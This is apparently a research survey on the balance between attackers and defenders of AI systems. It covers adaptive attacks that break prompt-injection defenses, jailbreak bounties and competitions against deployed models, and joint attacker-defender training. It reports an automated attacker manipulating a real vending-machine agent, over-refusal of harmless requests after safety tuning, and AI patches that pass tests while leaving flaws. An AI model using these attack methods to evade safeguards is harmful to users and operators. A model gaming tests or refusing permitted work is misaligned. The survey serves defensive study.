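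Four early Llama models from Meta resisted attack far better than the formula predicted from their exam scores. Panfilov and colleagues think this was because of heavy safety tuning, which also made some of them refuse harmless requests, and possibly adversarial training. Later Llama models followed the general trend. So a developer can make a model more robust than its capability would predict, but the model may become less useful.

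An exam score is also a poor measure of attackers who specialize. The adversary that beat KataGo, for example, was a poor Go player, and gradient attacks need no general intelligence. The formula describes attackers who try to outwit a model in conversation, and even among them, scores in subjects such as psychology predicted success better than scores in science and mathematics. Human red-teamers can also reuse a trick across requests, which the automated attackers in this study did not do, so the forecast for human attackers is more likely to be too low than too high.

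### From small models to frontier systems

The adversarial training behind the measured slopes stopped at 11.6 billion parameters for Pythia and 7 billion for Qwen2.5, and Canale's main estimate stops at 2.6 billion. Extending these lines to the largest systems is risky even if they fit well. Canale proves that when a total cost is the sum of several power laws, a line fitted to small models underestimates the cost for large ones. Suppose the cost is

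N^0.5 + 0.001 × N^1.2

with N measured relative to the smallest model. Between N = 1 and N = 100 the second term hardly matters, and a researcher would estimate an exponent of about 0.5. At N = 100,000 the true cost is about four times what that estimate predicts, and it grows slightly faster than the model. Canale's spam data do curve upward a little, though the curvature was not statistically significant.

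Classifier experiments also leave out the ambiguity that kept longer thinking from helping in OpenAI's tests. An email is either spam or not, but people can reasonably disagree about whether an answer on chemistry or computer security is dangerous. Howe and colleagues did test refusals and found that larger Qwen2.5 models were consistently more robust. But the developer had already given those models safety training, and the team did no adversarial training on that task, so the team did not measure an offense-defense slope for a chatbot that refuses requests.

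The attacks and defenses also differ from those at the frontier. Gradient attacks need the model's parameters, which companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic keep private. Companies can also filter a model's inputs and outputs. Howe and colleagues point out that more efficient methods of adversarial training might produce a slope that favors the defender. They used a fixed set of attacks, while real attackers can design new ones for the defense they face.

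Finally, these experiments measure success rates of a few percent or more. Howe and colleagues tested each classifier on 500 examples, too few to measure rates far below 1%. For harms where one success is too many, the relevant slope is at far lower rates, where nobody has measured it.

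## Tests in which the attacker adapts to the defense

Most of the scaling experiments used attacks designed before the defense existed. Real attackers usually move after the defender, and researchers imitate this with adaptive attacks, which they design or tune against a specific defense.

### Why it helps to move second

Suppose there are two possible attacks and two possible defenses, and each defense stops only one attack, a different one in each case. If the defender chooses first, the attacker picks the attack that the chosen defense doesn't stop, and always wins. If the attacker chooses first, the defender always wins. If both pick at random without seeing the other's choice, each wins half the time. Both sides have the same resources in all three cases, and only the order of moves differs.

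More generally, let S(A, D) be the success rate of attack A against defense D. Then

max over A of [min over D of S(A, D)] ≤ min over D of [max over A of S(A, D)]

Let S(A, D) be the success rate of attack A against defense D. In the inequality max_A min_D S(A, D) ≤ min_D max_A S(A, D), the left side is the best an attacker can do by committing first, and the right side is the best a defender can do by committing first. An attacker who plays optimally therefore does at least as well moving second as moving first. A test with an old attack, A₀, measures S(A₀, D), which can't exceed the success rate of the best attack against D, so it can make a defense look stronger than it is but never weaker. The inequality doesn't limit the size of this error.

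A defender can recover some of the loss by being unpredictable. In the example, choosing between the two defenses at random for each query limits the attacker to a 50% success rate per query, even if the attacker knows the choice is random. But an attacker with five tries would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once, so randomness helps most when the defender can also limit attempts.

### The record with image classifiers

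Researchers first learned from work on image classifiers how misleading it can be to test a defense only with old attacks. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defenses from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on what they call obfuscated gradients. Attackers use gradients to work out how a small change to each pixel would affect the model's answer. Hiding or scrambling that information makes the standard attacks fail, but the altered images that fool the model still exist. The team developed a way around each of the three forms of obfuscation it found.

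Two years later, designers of defenses knew they should test against adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still got past 13 defenses from three leading conferences, even though the designers had attempted such tests. No single strategy would have worked against all 13. The team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each one needs careful tuning to its target.

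These counts aren't failure rates for defenses in general, because researchers choose which defenses to attack. Adversarial training has remained partly effective in these tests, as long as the developer searches for new attacks throughout training instead of collecting them beforehand.

Tuning an attack by hand takes expert time, which gives defenders some protection, but that protection may be shrinking. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025) tested whether AI agents could break image defenses by themselves. One agent broke 75% of simplified, exercise-like defenses but only 13% of real ones, and a stronger model broke 21% of the real ones. Models have become much better at programming since then, so an attacker probably needs less expert help now.

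### Twelve defenses for language models

Many designers of defenses for language models went back to testing against fixed lists of old attacks. In October 2025, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which tested 12 defenses against adaptive attacks. Most of these defenses had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

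Some defenses add instructions to the prompt, and others train the model on known attacks, filter its inputs and outputs, or rely on a test that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about. The team tested these defenses with gradients, reinforcement learning, automated search and human attackers. All four methods repeat the same steps: propose an attack, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and try to improve them.

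The table shows results for automated search against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which acted as an agent with tools such as email and calendars. The search could use up to 800 queries for each of 80 prompt injection cases. The old attack is a ready-made template. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed.

| Added defense | Old attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
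|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting (marks trusted text) | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (repeats the user's request) | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| MELON (compares two runs) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

MELON and PIGuard appeared to block the old attack every time. PIGuard also slowed the adaptive search the most, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with PIGuard as it did without a defense.

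Changing the model made more difference than adding most of these defenses. With no added defense, the search succeeded in 75% of cases against OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and needed a median of 58 queries. Spotlighting, which barely helped Gemini, lowered that rate to 47%, though the search's results varied a lot from run to run.

Knowing how a defense works helps an attacker, but less than being able to keep attacking it. The defense MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent takes the same actions in both runs, MELON flags them as caused by an injection. Against MELON on the open model Llama 3.3, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% with full information.

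The team also held a competition with more than 500 people and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person broke each of the 29 scenarios that allow a comparison, while the automated search broke 69% of them. Part of that gap comes from counting a scenario as broken if any participant broke it. Among people who tried all 29, the best broke 75%, and two others did worse than the search.

### What success rates leave out

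Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample compute because they wanted to know whether each defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. Their results therefore measure how much static tests overstate a defense's robustness, but not how the balance between offense and defense changes as optimization pressure increases.

A defense that counts as broken can still make attackers work harder. For one pair of tasks in the competition, MELON cut the share of submissions that succeeded against a reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Pro from 11.1% to 0.4%. An attacker would need about 28 times as many attempts per success, which matters if each attempt risks detection. But these rates are noisy. PromptGuard seemed to raise the success rate against another model from 9.3% to 23.8%, perhaps because different people attacked the two versions.

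The 12 defenses also don't include systems in which the agent plans its actions before it reads any untrusted text. The team left these out because the attacks would have failed in most of the chosen scenarios, since an injected instruction can't add a step to a plan that the agent has already fixed. But such an agent can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on what it reads.

Other defenses outside the model have also done well. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds to nine defense setups. Every setup that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked a secret. Ordinary program code that checked the model's answers before users saw them let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. Such a check works best when a developer can state exactly what must not get out, such as a password,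 and worst when the harm depends on meaning. Where such a check isn't possible, making a model more robust tends to make it less useful. *PISmith* (2026) reports that none of eight defenses, tested on 13 datasets, both performed well on ordinary tasks and resisted an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

### Defenses that change their answers

In the tests so far, only the attacker adapted. *The Adaptive Arms Race* (Tsingenopoulos, Rimmer and colleagues, 2023) lets both sides learn. The attacker sends an image classifier up to 5,000 altered images and sees only the label the classifier gives each one. It compares these labels to work toward an image that closely resembles the original but gets the label the attacker wants. An attack succeeds if the final image differs from the original by less than a fixed limit.

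Adversarial training alone didn't stop an attack called HSJA, which succeeded in all 100 test cases against both an ordinary model and an adversarially trained one. But the training nearly doubled the size of the smallest change the attack could find, which made the altered images somewhat easier to notice.

The team added what they call an active defense, which detects queries that resemble earlier suspicious ones and answers them with the model's second choice. This misleads the attacker's comparisons. It compares only the images, so spreading the queries over many accounts doesn't help the attacker. The defender uses reinforcement learning to tune how similar a query must be to trigger a false answer, and the attacker uses it to improve the attack and disguise its queries. The table shows success rates for HSJA and a second attack, BAGS, on small photographs, without adversarial training.

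| Attack | Active defense | HSJA | BAGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | None | 100% | 5% |
| Trained | None | 100% | 100% |
| Standard | Set by hand | 7% | 0% |
| Trained against this defense | Set by hand | 85% | 93% |
| Newly trained against this defense | Trained, then frozen | 2% | 30% |
| Frozen | Retrained against this attack | 0% | 0% |
| Still learning, best case for the attacker | Still learning | 23% | 5% |

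A newly trained attacker beat the trained defense up to 30% of the time, compared with 100% when there was no active defense. On handwritten digits, newly trained attacks succeeded more often, 36% and 39% of the time, compared with 74% and 78% without the defense. The side that adapted last usually gained, as the order-of-moves argument predicts, but further rounds of adaptation changed the success rates less and less.

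Combining adversarial training with an active defense worked better than using either alone. Adding adversarial training to the active defense lowered the newly trained BAGS attack's success rate from 30% to 9% on photographs and from 39% to 27% on digits. Accuracy on honest users' photographs stayed within 0.4 percentage points of its original level. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues conclude that active defenses are a necessary complement to hardening the model, but are insufficient by themselves. However, an active defense has nothing to detect if the attacker prepares the image on a similar model and submits it only once.

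### Training attacker and defender together

Before releasing a language model, a developer can train an attacking model and a defending model against each other. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to hope that this works. Suppose the defender scores zero for a plain refusal and below zero for a harmful answer. At an equilibrium, neither side can improve its result by changing only its own strategy. Every answer must then be safe, because if some prompt still drew a harmful answer, the attacker would switch to that prompt and the defender would do better by refusing it.

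Liu and colleagues' result describes the equilibrium where training would end, but they acknowledge that real training doesn't reach it exactly. The result doesn't show how close a given amount of training gets. "Safe" here means safe according to the model that does the scoring.

Liu and colleagues have a single model play both attacker and defender. Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, train two separate models, because a model that can write good attacks is unsafe to deploy. Their attacker is rewarded for getting the defender to treat harmful requests as harmless and harmless ones as harmful. They don't give it the exact opposite of the defender's reward, because it could then win by making the defender produce gibberish. *AgentSafeEvo* (2026), which extends joint training to agents that use tools, does use opposite rewards.

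Both teams tested the finished defender with existing attacks that adjust to its answers or use its gradients. The table shows their results for the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The two teams' tests differ, so only the changes within each study are comparable.

| Study | Attack | Before joint training | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Repeated rewriting | 30.5% | 18.5% |
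| Liu and colleagues | Automated optimization | 55.5% | 33.6% |
| Liu and colleagues | Planned conversation over several turns | 88% | 80% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Repeated rewriting | 45.0% | 7.2% |
| Paulus and colleagues | Gradient | 61.6% | 25.3% |

Joint training helped against every attack, but the conversation attack still succeeded four times in five. Neither team froze its defender and trained a new attacker against it from scratch. Researchers used that method to beat KataGo after nine rounds of the same kind of joint training.

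Some models also became less useful. After Paulus and colleagues' training, the Qwen model answered 94.4% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, down from 100%, and a Llama model answered 69.9%, down from 98.8%. Both models' scores for general knowledge barely changed. In Liu and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models kept their ability to follow instructions, but Llama's score on one measure fell by 13.5%.

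The attacker's adaptation seems to contribute to the benefit. When Paulus and colleagues stopped the attacker from improving, the defender did about as well on one set of jailbreaks, but the attack success rate on another nearly doubled, from 8.5% to 16.6%. Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86% of its attacks, so a defender could learn little from it. When the defender kept learning, no tactic accounted for more than 30% of attacks.

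### Whether the training carries over

When an attacker and a defender train together, a falling attack success rate can mean that the defender has improved, or only that the attacker has stopped improving. *CoDeL* (2026) reports that the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds of joint training against prompt injection. The attacker was able to learn, since its success rate rose from 27.3% to 66.2% when the defender was frozen. But the 3.2% applies only to an attacker that had trained alongside this defender.

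*Peer Pressure* (2026) identifies the same problem in training models to hide and detect flaws in code. When one attacker trained against one defender, each settled on a single strategy and stopped learning, much like the disengaged programs in Cartlidge's simulations, yet the defender's reward kept rising. The researchers therefore trained populations of models and judged progress using an outside attacker and opponents from earlier in training.

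A defender can also score well in training without getting better at stopping attacks. In a small experiment in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), a defender reached perfect accuracy on its training comparisons, but attacks still succeeded 57% to 65% of the time by the end, compared with 51% to 67% against a defender that was not updated. The experiment was run only once, and each defender update was short, so longer training might have worked.

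In the most direct test of a new attacker, *DARWIN*, Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an attacker that keeps adding to a library of strategies and learns which ones to combine. They tested it on the released defenders from two earlier joint-training projects. One was *MAGIC* (2026), whose developers alternated between training the attacker and training the defender, keeping the other frozen. The new attacker succeeded more than 92% of the time against all of these defenders.

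Qi and colleagues also trained a filter against their own attacker and saved versions of both at several stages. When they tested these against each other, as in a time-shift assay, a later attacker beat an early filter 84% of the time, while later filters resisted earlier attackers better. Some of the improvement carried over to families of attack excluded from the training. Those attacks succeeded 54% of the time against an early filter and 26% against the last one. They succeeded 49% of the time against a filter trained against an attacker with a fixed set of strategies. The final filter let through nearly all ordinary harmless requests, but it blocked a fifth of a set of harmless requests designed to resemble harmful ones.

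More recent defenses hold up better against adaptive attacks. *SecPO* (2026) combines adversarial training with a new training objective to resist prompt injection. With 800 attempts per task, the strongest attack succeeded against it in 8.8% of cases, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign, one of the 12 defenses that Nasr and colleagues beat. However, *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that the most robust model in a November 2026 comparison resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries but only 66% at the full budget.

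A developer can also update a defense after an attack appears. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) describes a defense that stores lessons from attacks outside the model it protects. Adding lessons from previously unseen attacks cut their success rate against a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 12.5% to 2.3%. The lower rate applies to attacks the defender had already studied, so it measures how well a developer can repair known weaknesses. The harm done before a repair depends on how quickly the developer finds the weakness.

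## Red-teaming of deployed AI systems

Commercial AI products often have defenses that research prototypes lack, such as filters, monitoring and staff who respond to new attacks. If these defenses are improving faster than attacks, newer products should take more work to break than older ones. A few testers have repeated the same measurement on successive products, so this prediction can be checked.

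### Expert hours per jailbreak

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, records how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that works across many harmful requests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems, released six months apart in 2024 and 2025, on requests for help with biological misuse. An expert broke the first in 10 minutes using a publicly known weakness. Breaking the second took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new jailbreak. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

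This is a large gain for the defender, but it can't be converted into an offense-defense slope because nobody has published what each system's safeguards cost. The slope would be about 1 if the second system's safeguards cost 40 times as much as the first's, and about 1.6, in the defender's favor, if they cost only ten times as much. Two systems are also too few to establish a trend, especially as AISI doesn't name them and they may come from different companies.

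Progress has been uneven. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies (2025) about AISI's tests, gave a figure of five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have worked hardest on defending against biological misuse, and AISI notes that refusing is easier when a type of request has few harmless uses. Basic jailbreaks that anyone can find still work on some recent systems. AISI has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and it thinks how strong a system's safeguards are depends mostly on how much effort the company puts into them.

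### Bounties for breaking a filter

Anthropic has published similar figures for two generations of Constitutional Classifiers, models that check what users ask and what Claude answers, and block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In the first bounty program, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a prototype, according to company figures quoted in MSPowerUser's *You won't easily jailbreak Anthropic's Claude AI models anymore*. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, and nobody found one.

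Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) acknowledges that the prototype refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of extra compute. Anthropic then built a more practical version and opened it to public attack in February 2025. The paper reports that this version held out for five days against 339 people, who made more than 300,000 attempts. Four of them eventually passed all eight levels of the challenge, one with a universal jailbreak. The practical version may have been easier to break than the prototype, or the public challenge may have attracted better attackers.

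*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) explains that even this version required enough compute to limit its use in products. The second generation uses a detector that needs little compute to check the model's internal activity during every exchange. Only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that uses more compute and examines the question and answer together. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives the results.

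| | First generation, practical version | Second generation |
|---|---|---|
| Added compute | 23.7% | about 1% |
| Harmless requests refused because of the filter | 0.38% | 0.05% |
| Attempts by red-teamers | over 300,000 | 198,000 |
| Universal jailbreaks found | 1 | 0 |

The clearest improvement is that Anthropic cut the filter's extra compute by more than 95% and its refusals of harmless requests by 87%. In the terms of the first section, a better design raised the constant c, so the defender gets more protection from the same amount of compute.

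The last row is weak evidence that the new filter is also harder to break. At the public challenge's rate of one universal jailbreak per 300,000 attempts, red-teamers would have about an even chance of finding none in 198,000. A separate comparison provides stronger evidence. Having one classifier read questions and answers together cut successful jailbreaks by more than half. Red-teamers found one high-risk vulnerability in the second generation, but it was not a universal jailbreak.

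A jailbreak can also get past the filter but give the attacker poor answers. Under some jailbreaks, Claude's score on a test of advanced science questions fell from 74% to as low as 32%. Counting every jailbreak that gets past the filter equally overstates what attackers gain, although Anthropic warns that attackers may find methods that weaken the model less.

### Public competitions

Competitions bring in far more attackers than a company or government institute can employ. Gray Swan, a company that runs them, organized a month-long contest with AISI in March and April 2025. Participants attacked AI agents in simulated settings such as finance and customer support. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up contest held in late 2025. The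 ranges for individual models in the first contest come from Gray Swan.

| | Spring 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Attempts | about 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Successes per 100 attempts | 3.4 | 3.2 |
| Range between models | 1.47% to 6.49% | 0.5% to 8.5% |

Security may have changed between the two contests even though the averages were similar, because the rules changed. In the first contest, attackers could either type directly into the chat or place text in material the agent would read. In the second, they could only do the latter, and in most scenarios they also had to keep the agent's final answer from revealing the attack. Limiting attackers to hidden instructions probably made success more likely, since these had worked almost five times as often as direct ones in the first contest. Requiring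 them to conceal the attack made success less likely.

The most robust models may have improved. In the first contest, every model failed in every type of task that attackers tried. In the second, Claude Opus 4.5 withstood about 12,000 attempts without failure in 24 of the 37 scenarios in the final count, while Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all 37.

Successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to attempts. Dziemian and colleagues also counted repeated successes in the same scenario, so the rise doesn't mean that attackers kept defeating new ones. Opus 4.5's record suggests that attackers returned to the scenarios where it was weak.

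### Transfer between models

In both contests, attacks often worked on more than one model. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk about the first contest, Zou put the share that transferred at 15% to 50%. Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks from the second contest against all the models and found that transfer depended on which model an attack had first beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5.

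An attacker who succeeds against the strongest model can reuse much of that work against other models. A defender can block many existing attacks by switching to a more robust model, but running several models side by side gives less protection than if the models' weaknesses were independent.

### Whether better models resist better

In both contests, a model's score on GPQA, the science test, explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness. More capable models did slightly better on average, but in the second contest the link was too weak to be statistically significant with 13 models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 had nearly the same GPQA score, yet attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi.

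Panfilov and colleagues found a much stronger link between capability and robustness, but their targets included far weaker models. Among leading systems, differences in safety training seem to matter more than capability. Capability may still improve robustness among one company's models, which are presumably trained in more similar ways. Attacks succeeded 1.3% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.0% against the more capable Sonnet 4.5 and 0.5% against Opus 4.5.

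Longer reasoning had no consistent effect. In the first contest, it helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. When Dziemian and colleagues reran the successful attacks, 35% worked on Kimi K2 without reasoning and 30% with it.

### Google's automated attackers

Companies can't hire enough people to test every new version of an agent, so they increasingly use automated attackers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google did this for Gemini. The attackers tried to write a single piece of text that would make the model leak private information in many different conversations. Against an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash, producing a highly successful attack cost less than $10.

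Google then used these methods to generate thousands of attacks, paired them with examples of the right response, and trained Gemini 2.5 on the pairs. It also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outcomes. Google then ran three attack methods from scratch against the new model. The email tool in the table appeared in the training data, but the calendar tool did not.

| Attack method | Email: Gemini 2.0 | Email: Gemini 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 | Calendar: Gemini 2.5 |
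|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average success rate fell from 89% to 42%. But an attacker can choose the best method, which still worked more than half the time on email and almost every time on the calendar. TAP also needed fewer queries to produce its best attack on Gemini 2.5 than on Gemini 2.0.

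Testing Gemini 2.5 only with old attacks would have made it look much more secure. In a separate test, attacks that Google had developed against Gemini 2.0 worked 92% of the time on that model and 18% of the time on Gemini 2.5.

A warning in the prompt not to reveal private information cut TAP's success on the calendar from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had limited TAP's success to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so most of the protection in this case came from the warning rather than the training. The warning's drawback is that users sometimes want an assistant to share private information with someone they trust.

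### OpenAI's attacker for its browser agent

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a similar program for a web-browsing agent. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train an attacker that could test each attack in a simulator and revise it based on the agent's response. The attacker found a new class of attacks, and OpenAI trained the agent to resist them and released the new version to all users.

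OpenAI's attacker can read the agent's full reasoning, which the company hides from outsiders. The company hopes this access and its large supply of compute will let it find attacks before outsiders do. If it does, automation could help the defender more than the attacker, at least when a company keeps its model private. OpenAI still considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and gives no success rates for the browser agent.

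OpenAI published many more figures for a later attacker, GPT-Red. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained it with about as much compute as OpenAI used for the reinforcement learning of its recent GPT-5 models. GPT-Red earned reward for successful attacks, and the models it attacked earned reward for resisting and finishing their original tasks. In early trials with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Training against many defenders pushed it to look for each one's weaknesses.

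In smaller experiments that trained attackers and defenders together, later attackers were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking defenders from every stage of training. The defenders also became more robust than defenders trained against a fixed attacker. Both results are signs of an escalating arms race, and there was no obvious cycling.

OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, compares GPT-Red with people in a copy of the late-2025 competition. GPT-Red found a working attack on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers found one in 13%. Being able to test attacks on the target explains part of this gap. GPT-5.5, which was not specially trained to attack, roughly matched the humans when it wrote a single attack and did much better when it could test its attempts first. Wallace and colleagues say people may still find kinds of attack that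 GPT-Red misses.

GPT-Red also succeeded outside these test scenarios, against an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing on a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut an expensive item's price to $0.50, order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order.

### Results for the newly trained model

OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train its next model, GPT-5.6. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections then succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version in most of OpenAI's comparisons. Attacks hidden in material an agent reads succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, and 3.32% and 2.94% of the time against two other versions. OpenAI reports that on its hardest direct-injection test, Sol failed one-sixth as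 often as the company's best model from four months earlier, and that ordinary abilities did not suffer.

The order of training helps explain these low rates. GPT-Red had trained against models up to GPT-5.5, and GPT-5.6 then trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so the defender had the last round of training. GPT-Red could still query GPT-5.6 and revise its attacks, which makes this a harder test than replaying old attacks. When OpenAI replayed human attacks from the competition, none worked on GPT-5.6. But OpenAI doesn't report training a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6, which is the kind of test KataGo failed.

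GPT-5.6 did less well on the strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of its training. In these tests, it resisted between just over half and 89% of attacks. Some of the apparent failures may be grading errors. The tests also left out protections outside the model, so the results probably overstate the risk in a finished product.

### Injection rates at Anthropic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results on a benchmark that Gray Swan built from its competitions. The results give the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once within a given number of attempts. The models appear in order of release, from June to September 2026.

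| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |

The lowest attack success rate for another company's model was 9.2% after 15 attempts, for Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most other models were between 24% and 53%. A filter for dangerous topics passed 23% of Fable 5.1's test runs to an older Claude model, but this doesn't explain the improvement, since attacks succeeded at similarly low rates whichever model answered.

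Extending the series further back could mislead. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives an attack success rate of 33.6% after ten attempts for a model from late 2025. The rate for Fable 5.1 is 0.7%, but Gray Swan has since changed the scenarios and attacks. Anthropic also stopped reporting results for some older models that had been targets in the competitions, because attackers had tailored their attacks to those models, which would have made newer models look better than they were.

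The benchmark uses a fixed set of attacks. In its coding tasks, attackers had a 0.3% chance of beating Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts. In other coding tasks, the adaptive attacker described in the first section succeeded on 9.26% of individual attempts. Neither test used Anthropic's injection detectors. The tasks and attackers differ, but a gap that large suggests that much of the improvement is against attacks that already exist. That improvement still matters because many real attackers copy methods that others have found.

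### Gaps in the published record

Each company chooses which tests to publish. OpenAI's main figures come from an attacker it built, and Anthropic's come from a benchmark on which its models lead. VentureBeat describes an outside test of GPT-5.2 by the company Promptfoo, in which jailbreak success rose from 4.3% to 78.5% when attackers could continue over several turns. OpenAI's report on that model had no equivalent figure.

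People also disagree about what counts as a successful attack. SecurityWeek reports that when a researcher publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, Anthropic replied that some of the answers had not come from that model and that the rest contained only freely available information. Companies have an interest in counting few successes, while bounty hunters have an interest in counting many. The counts from the spring 2025 competition are more reliable because government experts in Britain and the United States settled appeals.

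The gains also apply mostly to models that companies run on their own servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model, switch off its filters and cheaply remove its trained refusals. The developer can't patch the downloaded copies. Davies estimated that open-weight models are 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones, and AISI has seen much less progress in protecting open-weight models.

Making a closed model harder to jailbreak is still useful if it delays when many people can misuse a new capability. AISI calls this delay an adaptation buffer. It gives governments and companies time to prepare other protections, and its length depends partly on how soon an open-weight model has the same capability. In December 2025, AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind closed ones.

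## AI in software attack and defense

Software maintainers can often fix a flaw permanently, while developers who train a chatbot to resist jailbreaks rarely can. AI should therefore help defenders more in software, as long as they find flaws before attackers do and fix them quickly. Controlled tests measure how well models find and fix flaws. Records from 2026 show what happened when people had to check the models' findings, write patches and install them.

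### A contest to find and repair flaws

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. According to *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2026), teams built systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organizers planted flaws in the programs, so they knew how many there were to find. DARPA reports large gains between the semifinal in August 2024 and the final a year later.

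| Share of planted flaws | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Found | 37% | 86% |
| Patched | 25% | 68% |

The percentages for the final are based on a total of 63 flaws. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* reports that the systems found 54 flaws and patched 43, or about 80% of those they found. The slides in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* use a total of 70 known flaws, which lowers the share found to 77% and the share patched to 61%.

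A patch took 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about $152. The teams searched 54 million lines of code and spent $359,000 on computing. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted. They patched 11 of these, all in Java programs, but none of the six in C programs. DARPA then paid the finalists to look for flaws in important open-source software, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that they had found 83 by March 2026.

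Repair of the planted flaws nearly kept up with discovery, and both were cheap. But no outside maintainer had to accept the patches, and no customer had to install them. The contest also had no attackers, so it can't show which side gains more when both spend money on AI.

### When a patch only looks right

Results are less encouraging for harder flaws. *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet, 2026) tested whether ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could patch six recent, serious and complex flaws in real software. In some runs the model had one try, while in others it could revise its patch after automatic checks, or explore the code freely. A patch succeeded only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and didn't wrongly change how the program behaved.

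Few patches met that standard. The models often blocked some routes to the flaw and missed others. Sometimes they added a check that satisfied the tests but left the underlying mistake in place, or fixed the immediate problem but changed the program's behavior. Mierczuk and colleagues conclude that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause new problems or hide old ones than to fix known flaws.

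Six complex flaws can't establish a typical success rate, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. The rate matters less than the difference in what counts as success, since an exploit needs only one route that works, while a patch has to close every route and keep the program running. Anderson's asymmetry, in which an attacker needs one flaw and a defender must find nearly all of them, therefore also applies within a single flaw. A patch that only looks right may be worse than a late one, because the maintainer closes the report and the published change shows attackers where to look.

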